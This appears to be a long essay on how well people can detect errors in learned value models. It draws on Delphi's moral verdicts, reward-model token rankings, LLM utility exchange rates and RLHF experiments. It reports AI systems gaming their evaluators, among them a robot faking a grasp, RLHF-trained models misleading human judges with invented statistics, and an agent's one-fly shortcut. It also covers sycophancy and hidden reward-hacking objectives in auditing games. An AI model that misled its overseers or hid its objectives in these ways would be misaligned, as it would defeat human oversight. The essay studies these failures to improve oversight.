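We can't estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from two cases. Even if the rings were a random pick from all the errors in Go programs, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate after one success would run from 2.5% to 100%. The two cases are also not a random sample, since both became famous because of how they turned out.

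The rings are also weak evidence about whether people can find an error without help. Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo to practise and analyse games after it appeared in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited the weakness before a machine searched for it. Once the machine had found it, people could explain it, reproduce it against other programs and choose new training positions. Hibbard's critics did not need such a search, because he had said what his machine would maximise and they could work out the consequences. KataGo's network contains no comparable statement. A critic of a learned value model may likewise need a machine to find which of the model's conclusions to examine.

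She would also have more trouble than a Go player discovering her own false alarms. AlphaGo's developers let it play move 37, so experts could watch what followed and revise their opinion. If the commentators had vetoed the move, AlphaGo would have played something more conventional, and they might never have learned that their doubts were mistaken. People who stop a machine from acting on a sound but surprising conclusion about what they want might never learn of their mistake either.

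## Learned models of moral judgement and preference, read by people

A model that has learned human values from examples doesn't list its conclusions, so someone has to elicit them before people can judge them. Researchers have done this by letting the public ask questions, scoring every possible one-word answer, and collecting thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes. All of these methods revealed conclusions that almost anyone would reject. The methods differ in how much searching was needed to find these conclusions, and in how certain we can be that the model was at fault rather than the way it was questioned.

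### Four million questions for Delphi

Delphi is a language model that predicts how people would judge everyday actions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples built from crowdworkers' judgements (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Many of the situations came from sources such as an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A user types in an action, and Delphi classifies it as good, bad or a matter of discretion and gives a short phrase such as "it's rude".

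Delphi can serve as a value model, though it is not quite one because it doesn't choose actions. In one experiment, another program generated five candidates for the next sentence of a story, and Delphi's ratings determined which to keep. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games.

On questions held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt. Delphi also handled changes of context well. Its verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

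Part of the high score comes from lenient marking. Delphi chose the right one of the three classes for an action 80.4% of the time, but the figure rises to 93.5% if "good" and "discretionary" count as the same answer. Jiang and colleagues sensibly merged them because it hardly matters whether eating apples is good or merely allowed. They also asked crowdworkers whether 1,000 of Delphi's phrases were plausible, and a majority accepted 91.2% of them.

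They then put Delphi online, and the public sent it more than four million queries. A later revision of the paper lists some mistaken verdicts, without crediting whoever found them. Delphi called performing genocide "wrong", but "okay" if it creates jobs. It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but "okay" if others don't see it. It judged practising the drums fine at noon and 12:15, but rude at 12:30.

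### How a good average can hide an absurd verdict

The 92.8% is an average over test questions that resemble the training questions, because both came from the same collections. People who write to advice columns ask about weddings and flatmates, not genocide with economic benefits, so Delphi could learn little about such cases from the training data, and the test was unlikely to expose the gap.

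Jiang and colleagues trace this kind of error to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions. A rule that counts "if it creates jobs" in an action's favour will be right about nearly everything people ordinarily ask. Suppose that one test question in 10,000 (an invented figure) attaches an innocent benefit to an atrocity. If Delphi got all of these wrong, its score would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point.

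The researchers also tested Delphi beyond the original collections, on 259 cases they wrote with added or altered context. It got 88.7% right, which leaves about 29 errors. This test is harder, but it covers only the contexts the researchers thought of, while members of the public asked whatever they liked. Even if every public query had been ordinary, an error rate of 7.2% would have produced nearly 300,000 wrong answers in four million, so people were bound to see some.

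Users needed no training to reject the genocide verdict. Like the asthma rule that doctors rejected, it was a single short claim that contradicted something they firmly believed. The error about drums is harder to catch because each of the three verdicts is reasonable by itself, so only someone who asks about several times of day will notice the inconsistency.

Other errors are visible only to some people. Delphi's verdict on eating with the left hand in India was "it's normal", although many people there consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi mainly reflects the moral expectations of the United States in this century. Crowdworkers who share those expectations would probably accept the verdict, so testing Delphi against more of them would not reveal the mistake. To detect such an error, a critic has to know something that the people who supplied the training judgements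 did not.

None of these errors is structural in the strict sense, because a network as large as Delphi's can represent the rule that no number of jobs excuses genocide, just as a Go program's network can represent a ring of stones. But training on more questions of the usual kind would do little to teach Delphi that rule.

### Description or advice

Talat and colleagues (2021) made the sharpest criticism, directed at the whole project, in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They rejected the claim that Delphi models descriptive ethics (what people believe) and called it an inconsistent model of normative ethics (how people ought to behave). They also warned researchers against assuming a future in which applications must depend on automated moral judgements without human involvement.

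Jiang and colleagues replied that reporting common moral beliefs doesn't mean endorsing them. The World Values Survey has reported such beliefs since 1981 without being seen as an attempt to enforce the majority's opinions. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a survey reports what percentage of people in a country hold a view, while Delphi outputs a verdict such as "it's wrong".

The dispute affects what counts as an error. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of them, and the researchers counted every failure as bias. It failed most often on statements about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict.

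But a sentence about the rights people "have" can also describe the world as it is, and in some places poor people lack rights that the Declaration grants them. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the failures fell to 0.2%, or from about 105 statements to about 15. Most of the apparent errors therefore depended on one word. Some may have been false alarms, in which Delphi correctly described an unequal world and the test marked it wrong. The researchers acknowledge this tension and say that some failures may also come from misread sentences. The failures that remained after the wording changed are better evidence of bias.

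To reduce such biases, the researchers took 78,131 queries from the public website, most of them about gender, race or other identities, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. They added the results to the training data. The new model, Delphi+, failed on 0.68% of the original statements about rights, roughly half as many as before. Its score on the ordinary test questions barely changed, from 93.5% to 93.4%, so people could not have detected the problem or the improvement from that score alone.

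The public's questions clearly helped here, but it is less clear whether its objections did, because the researchers chose frequent queries and paid annotators decided which answers were wrong. The annotators saw Delphi's answer before giving their own. In the experiments on apartment prices, people who saw a model's figure first stayed closer to it even when it was badly wrong, so some annotators may have accepted bad answers from Delphi.

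We don't know how good the users were as critics. The absurd verdicts on record are the ones that somebody noticed, and the four million anonymous queries don't show how many other absurd verdicts users accepted.

### Every possible one-word answer

Delphi's users had to think of the right question, but with a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, researchers can fix the question and examine every answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the reply. Tokens are the units in which language models process text, including words, parts of words, emoji and scraps of computer code. One of the two model families they used has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the other has about 256,000.

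They did this for ten openly available reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Nine ranked in the top 20 on the RewardBench benchmark, so they were good models by the usual standard.

The highest-scoring words were mostly pleasant. One small model's included "love", "wonder" and "hope", along with "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model from the same developer gave "freedom" its highest score. The lowest-scoring words were stranger. The first model understandably gave its lowest scores to words for rape and murder, slurs and "Hitler", but also to "blacks" and "pathologist". The second model's lowest scores went mainly to fragments of code, and "homosexuals" scored below almost all of them.

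Christian and colleagues suspect this comes from training meant to make systems harmless. If the names of certain groups appear mostly in answers that people rejected as offensive, a reward model can learn to penalise the names themselves. The explanation is plausible, but the developers have documented their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm it.

A search over short sequences of tokens supports this to some extent. The word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers both when the researchers asked for the greatest thing and when they asked for the worst thing ever. A model that had learned to rate Jews as bad should have scored the word highly as an answer to the question about the worst thing. The model they tested seems instead to penalise any mention of Jews. Someone who had read only the answers about the greatest thing could easily have noticed that something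 was wrong but misunderstood what it was.

### Why the extremes matter

Reading the ends of such a list can reveal large errors that a random check would probably miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. About one answer in 30,000 will then score at least four points too high. A random check of 100 answers has a 0.3% chance of including one. A list that scores every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary as an answer will contain about four, and they will be at the top if the answers are otherwise equally good.

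Training a language model on the reward also pushes it toward whatever scores well, so an error at the top of the list matters more than one of the same size in the middle. The system learns to avoid what is at the bottom, so a low score for the name of a minority is a concern even though no system will seek it out. How far a system moves toward high scores depends on how hard it searches for them. Using Delphi's ratings to pick the best of five sentences is a very weak search, and readers found the resulting stories more considerate than those written without Delphi.

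Christian and colleagues also looked for longer answers with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best single token for the smallest model, "LOVE", had scored 4.6, but the algorithm found that "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4. When they asked the same model for the worst thing ever, without requiring one word, one of the highest-scoring answers it found began "PHD HERE" and ended "This famous response WINS!" Anyone can see what is wrong with this answer. As with the trained opponent that exposed the rings in Go, the algorithm found the error and people only had to recognise it.

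It is uncertain how much of this reaches the systems people use. Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from its earlier behaviour, and Christian and colleagues say they don't know how a reward model's oddities interact with that limit.

### What the lists do not show

People can quickly judge the ends of a list, but they can't see an error spread thinly over all of it. Christian and colleagues found such an error by statistical analysis. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, though no single word on the list looks wrong as a result. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever. Some of this arises because pleasant words are also common. After the researchers allowed for that, the relationship remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".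 They suggest that this kind of bias may contribute to the bland style of many language models.

A list also cannot show by itself what people would have ranked differently. For this the researchers turned to EloEverything, a website where visitors see two entries from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. More than 12,000 users had made 1.8 million such choices about over 7,000 things, people and concepts. The researchers had the reward models rank the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. These are some of the larger disagreements, with ranks rounded:

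| Item | Human rank | Average rank across reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 17 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The average correlation between a reward model's ranking and the human one was 0.29 by Kendall's τ, which means that the two rankings put a little under 65% of pairs of items in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings of two reward models matched on about 78% of pairs. One model ranked "Sports bra" first. The match with the human ranking was weaker among the 100 items that people ranked lowest. Users ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher.

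Not every gap in the table is an error. The website's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a different question. It is also not a mistake to think that love is greater than the universe. The low rank of "Black people" is much harder to excuse, and the two sources of evidence agree about it.

The critics here were the researchers, who could see the ends of the lists and the human ranking. They did not test whether other readers would find the same faults, or how many faults a reader of the lists would miss. Counting missed faults requires a model whose faults someone already knows, for instance because they deliberately gave it a hidden objective.

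### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers can also infer a language model's own preferences from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed language models two outcomes at a time and required them to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

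They then looked for a set of utilities that would account for the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the gap between the utilities into a probability between 0 and 1. If the gap is zero, each outcome wins half the time.

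A fitting procedure will produce utilities from any answers, even random ones, so Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, whose preferences were also more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

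U(N) = a ln N + b

An exchange rate is the ratio between the amounts of two things at which their utility curves give the same value. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christians were worth one atheist. Pakistani lives ranked above Chinese lives, which ranked above American lives. GPT-4o's choices also placed its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people over another's.

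Nobody could have noticed this from a single answer. The researchers found it by fitting curves to many choices, and once they charted the result, readers could reject the conclusion as easily as Delphi's verdict on genocide. But those readers were judging a number from the researchers' model of GPT-4o's choices, and that model could be wrong too.

### Could the rates be an artefact?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined studies that use survey questions to decide which culture's values a language model shares. These studies rest on three assumptions: that the result is a property of the model and not of the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture. Khan and colleagues tested all three and concluded that the surveys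 have significant limitations and need systematic checks. The same doubt applies to the exchange rates, which also come from answers to questions that researchers designed.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They repeated their questions in seven languages, with typos, different phrasing, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B", and in the middle of long programming tasks. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across these variations.

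That is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but it says much less about the exchange rates. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the rate between them is

N₁/N₂ = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a )

so a modest shift in utility can change the rate several times over. Suppose that a is 0.2 and that utilities across all outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose that each change of wording moves every outcome's utility at random by about 0.2, and that it moves all the outcomes for one country together. Two wordings would still give utilities with a correlation of 0.96. The exchange rate between two countries, however, would typically be off by a factor of about four in one direction or the other. (These numbers are invented, and the real shifts may be smaller.) The published checks compare whole sets of utilities, which include kayaks and asteroid impacts, and a high correlation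 across such a range is compatible with large changes in the rate between two countries. Repeating the chart itself for every wording would be a more direct test.

The order of the options also affects the answers. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever option was A. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which a model can't express directly when it may only answer "A" or "B". Averaging over both orders made their utilities predict other choices better, which supports this interpretation. But these answers show only that GPT-4o values the car at somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, a tenfold range as wide as the reported gap between the values it places on American and Japanese lives.

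Consistency doesn't rule out an artefact either. A model might favour Pakistani over American lives because it assumes that Americans are more likely to get other help. If it made that assumption every time, its choices would look like a coherent preference. That assumption would not explain why Japanese lives came out so far ahead, though. Asking GPT-4o what it values cannot settle whether the preference is an artefact, since training may have taught it to give the acceptable reply.

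Better evidence would come from what a model does when nobody mentions preferences, for example when it divides a medical budget between countries. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to this by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict some behaviour outside the forced choices, but many answers did not match them, and results from questions about paintings may not carry over to decisions about lives.

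For now, the ten-to-one rate is a strong reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about how GPT-4o would treat people. A reader who finds the rate appalling is right, but may be wrong to infer that GPT-4o would act on it.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's values with better ones, using a simulated citizens' assembly as the standard. Another language model, Llama 3.3, simulated six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from American census data, and the researchers trained a smaller model to match the votes. They report that this reduced political bias, including in situations that the training had not covered. But they had also found that the utilities of language models grow more alike as the models become more capable. Llama 3.3 may therefore share some of the faults that the assembly was supposed to correct, in which case its simulated citizens will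 not object to them.

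## Evaluators who approve of wrong results

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements instead of a hand-written goal. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to what she wanted. An algorithm fitted a reward model to her choices, and the robot learned whatever behaviour scored well with the model. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. Another robot was supposed to grasp a ball. It put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the evaluators approved.

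The robot could learn this without intending to deceive anyone. These systems start by moving at random, and presumably some early movements happened to put the hand in front of the ball. Evaluators mistook them for grasps, the reward model learned to score them highly, and training made them more common. The researchers could fix the problem only because they had noticed it. They drew thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

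The doctors who rejected the asthma rule were judging a finished model. But when developers train a system on people's judgments, those judgments also determine which errors people see next.

### How approval selects for the errors people miss

Suppose that 60% of a system's answers to hard questions are right, 30% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a subtle one. An evaluator approves 70% of the right answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the subtly wrong ones, which read better than many right answers. In each round of training, developers keep the answers she approved and adjust the system to produce answers in the same proportions. These made-up figures lead to the following, with some rounding:

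| Rounds of training | Right | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Approved | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54% | 70% |
| 1 | 78% | 6% | 17% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 78% | 1% | 21% | 74% | 13% |
| 5 | 63% | 0% | 37% | 77% | 10% |
| 10 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 83% | 10% |

The evaluator always catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, but her overall hit rate falls from 70% to 10% because training removes the errors she can catch. At first, the system gives more right answers as a result. Later, subtle errors replace the right answers, while approval keeps rising. This happens partly because she sometimes rejects right answers. If she approved every right answer, her hit rate would still fall to 10%, but subtle errors could never replace right answers.

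Developers of language models call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about an idealised version of it. For any type of behaviour,

change in its share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of answers that show the behaviour before training. Training gives each answer a weight that rises with its reward. The average weight is m₁ for answers that show the behaviour, m₀ for the others and Z overall. In their theorem the weight is e^(βr), where r is the reward and β the strength of training, but the formula also works for the example above if the weight is the chance of approval. In the first round, subtle errors have p = 0.1 and m₁ = 0.9, while m₀ is 0.5 and Z is 0.54. The change is about 0.067, which takes their share from 10% to 17%.

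A behaviour therefore spreads if answers that show it receive more weight on average than answers that don't, regardless of what anyone intended. It hardly spreads if the system almost never shows it at first, because p is then close to zero.

Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then drew several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where the agreeing answers had scored higher, and more likely to be truthful on the rest.

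The researchers also derive a remedy, subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. The penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement with a false belief, so it can only correct a fault that somebody has already identified.

### Three minutes to judge an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects people's hit rates. In their first task, a language model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could write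 tests and run it.

Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. To determine which answers were right, the researchers used the verdicts of readers without a time limit for the passages and an average of 34 tests per problem for the programs.

They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

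| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

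Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% in the first, from 53% to 30% in the second and from 70% to 52% in the third. After training, evaluators caught fewer wrong answers on the passages than they would have by guessing at random. Wen and colleagues counted accepted errors only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the fall.

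Lack of effort doesn't explain it either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540). Before training, the model often argued inconsistently for wrong answers or cited evidence that made no sense. Afterwards it argued consistently for one side, using invented statistics or well-chosen quotations. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear layout made the error easy to find.

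The researchers also trained models on actual correctness instead of approval. Correctness rose, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers increased much less than it did with approval training. This is good evidence that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than training in general.

The exact figures warrant caution because the models dated from 2023 and had only 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were few and had little time. The reward for programs was crude, although it matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The researchers also knew the right answers to the tasks. Developers who train a value model on approval have no such answers to check against, so they would see approval rise as it did here and might not discover that hit rates had fallen.

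*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48% on the baseline. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false. These results, like those of Shapira and colleagues, concern ratings, language and reward scores, but don't include new hit rates for people. Systems in 2026 are far more capable than the ones Wen's evaluators judged and make fewer errors on questions this easy, but the remaining errors may be harder to see.

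### Reading approval correctly

If developers know what an evaluator mistakenly believes, they may still be able to learn from her approval. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the robot hand to explain this. Suppose an evaluator approves when the hand is only in front of the ball, and the developers know she thinks it has grasped the ball. They can then conclude that she values grasping, and reward the robot for real grasps.

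Their theory describes behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. Let R(ω) be how much the evaluator values feature ω. Let λ(ω) be how strongly the feature is actually present, and ε(ω) how strongly she believes it is. Then

true value = Σ λ(ω) · R(ω)

feedback = Σ ε(ω) · R(ω)

In the robot hand example, grasping is the only feature and has a value of 1. The trick's true value is 0 because λ is 0, but the evaluator's feedback is 1 because ε is 1. Ordinary RLHF treats the feedback as the true value. Developers who know ε can infer R from the feedback.

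This doesn't always give a unique answer. Suppose there are two features, grasping the ball and lifting it, and in every clip the evaluator believes that the robot did both or neither. If her feedback is 1 when she believes it did both, the values of the two features add up to 1, but she might care only about grasping, only about lifting, or about both. A clip in which she believes the robot grasped the ball without lifting it would show which of these is true, but more clips of the same kind would not.

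In Lang and Forré's general characterisation of the ambiguity, two sets of values are indistinguishable if they would produce the same feedback on everything the evaluator sees. This matters when the two sets differ on some behaviour that is possible in the environment. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough that developers can produce every possible combination of features by adding and subtracting multiples of them. Even an evaluator who is wrong about every clip can reveal what she values, provided that the developers know what she believes each time.

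That condition is hard to meet. Developers who wrongly assume that the evaluator sees through the trick will conclude that she likes hands in front of balls. This would be a structural error in their model of her beliefs, and her further approval would strengthen it. The approach also assumes that value is a weighted sum of features and that developers know which features are really present.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI system but have not yet tested this. Even if it works, it won't raise the evaluator's hit rate. She will still approve of the fake grasp, and somebody else will have to know that she was fooled.

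### Answer what you know, otherwise defer

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and suggest that people may have answered a question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the model's. That would make the result weaker evidence that people can supervise a system that knows more than they do.

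On the general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.60 in those that ended in a wrong one. People who sent no messages did best. If cross-examining the model had helped, one would expect the opposite. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may have asked more about harder questions. The pattern also didn't appear in the study's other task, which used long stories that people had no time to read in full. Recchia and colleagues therefore say only that this strategy probably contributed to the result.

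The strategy can do well even if nobody detects errors in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 75% right, whether or not she knows them. If she answers the questions she knows and leaves the rest to the model, together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 82.5%, which is 7.5 points better than the model alone. If the model improves to 99%, she adds only 0.3 points. If it already knows everything she knows, she adds nothing and no longer meets the first condition for a useful critic, which is to know something the model doesn't.

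*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes an experiment on questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions and could talk to a version of GPT-3.5 about them. The model had correctly answered exactly three of each participant's four questions when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

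Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers. In the 192 cases where the original answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right answer 72 times (37.5%), but in 20 of those the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The most encouraging cases are the 40, about 21% of the errors, in which participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several questions. The overall score implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers.

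In the main experiment, which gave people more time and better sources, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions in similar fields. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. The researchers had told them that the model was usually but not always correct. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

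People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group beat a policy of always accepting GPT-4's answer. After their research, participants were more confident in its answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and treated this as confirmation. Like passing a statistical check, finding no contradiction is weak evidence unless the search is likely to expose an error. A non-lawyer's 20-minute search on a hearsay question is often unlikely to expose one.

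The evaluators were lay people judging specialist questions, and the models are now old. Recchia and colleagues say that one can learn little from the results about better methods of oversight. The experiments most resemble a value model's harder cases, where a person can't judge a conclusion without research and has heard that the AI is usually right.

### A single fly

Experts checking work in their own field have an easier task. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. These agents are language models that plan work and carry it out with software tools.

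One task used video of fruit flies under a small light that turned on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Its results fell within the accepted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

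The scientists caught this error because they looked at the procedure and knew how their field does such calculations. Anyone who checked only the output would have approved it. If developers had used that check to train the agent, they would have rewarded the shortcut, just as the evaluators in 2017 rewarded the fake grasp.

In another task, the agent had to decide from video when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. Looking for this pattern works like a well-chosen discrepancy in a posterior predictive check.

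Ryo also described an error that this plot might not reveal. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs, the legs still alternate and the plot looks plausible. Passi and Singh present this as a possible error, not as one that the laboratory missed.

Reviewing the procedure takes much more work than checking the result. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, and a person would have to read all of them to check how the agents reached a one-line answer. Few people will do this routinely, and Passi and Singh expect people to become less watchful as an agent becomes more reliable.

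This is qualitative evidence from a laboratory whose job was to find fault with agents, and which already knew roughly what results to expect. The report doesn't include counts of the errors the scientists caught and missed, so readers can't calculate a hit rate. It does support judging a value model's reasoning as well as its conclusion, at least where the conclusion looks acceptable.

### Critics with AI assistance

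People could do this with the help of an AI system, which could read all 7,230 words or point out the weak step in an argument, and leave the person to judge whether the objection is sound. People and search programs had already divided the work this way when the programs exposed KataGo's weakness with rings and the oddities of reward models.

Some evidence supports the reply. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise code written by another model. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

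Even a good critic can report more imaginary faults than real ones. If 10 programs in 100 are wrong, and the critic catches eight of them but also finds imaginary faults in a fifth of the sound ones, it will raise 26 alarms, of which 18 are false. Someone who can run the code can tell which alarms are real, but there may be no similar test for whether a value model has misjudged what people want.

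Experiments by Recchia and colleagues tested two kinds of AI assistance, with mixed results. In the first experiment, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They did better than the others when the model's original answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. Participants who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their answers.

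GPT-4's research questions did worse, making people less willing to believe its right answers but no more sceptical of its wrong ones. Specialists who examined the questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, has done better in some experiments. But these experiments usually compared it with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, which is easy to improve on. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method outperformed judges who simply saw a leading model's preferred answer. They also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended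 to do better only where people alone outperformed the AI alone.

AI assistance can help evaluators catch more errors, but training on their verdicts will still favour the errors that both they and the AI critic miss. This is an improvement if those errors are rarer, like the improvement from the white lines in the robot's scene. But developers still need a way to measure the errors that get through, and asking new evaluators is not enough. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the trained models misled people who had not supplied the training judgements, presumably because these people overlooked the same things as those who had. The researchers discovered this only because they had a full set of tests for each program and answers from readers who had no time limit.

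## Auditors searching a language model for a hidden objective

Researchers who plant faults in a model can count the ones auditors miss. In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to misbehave in a particular way and conceal it, and another group examines the model without knowing what the first group taught it. Researchers can then calculate a hit rate, which they could not do from the public's questions to Delphi.

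### Three teams out of four

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had teams of human auditors search a language model for a hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways its designers did not intend, and the researchers also trained the model to conceal it. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective.

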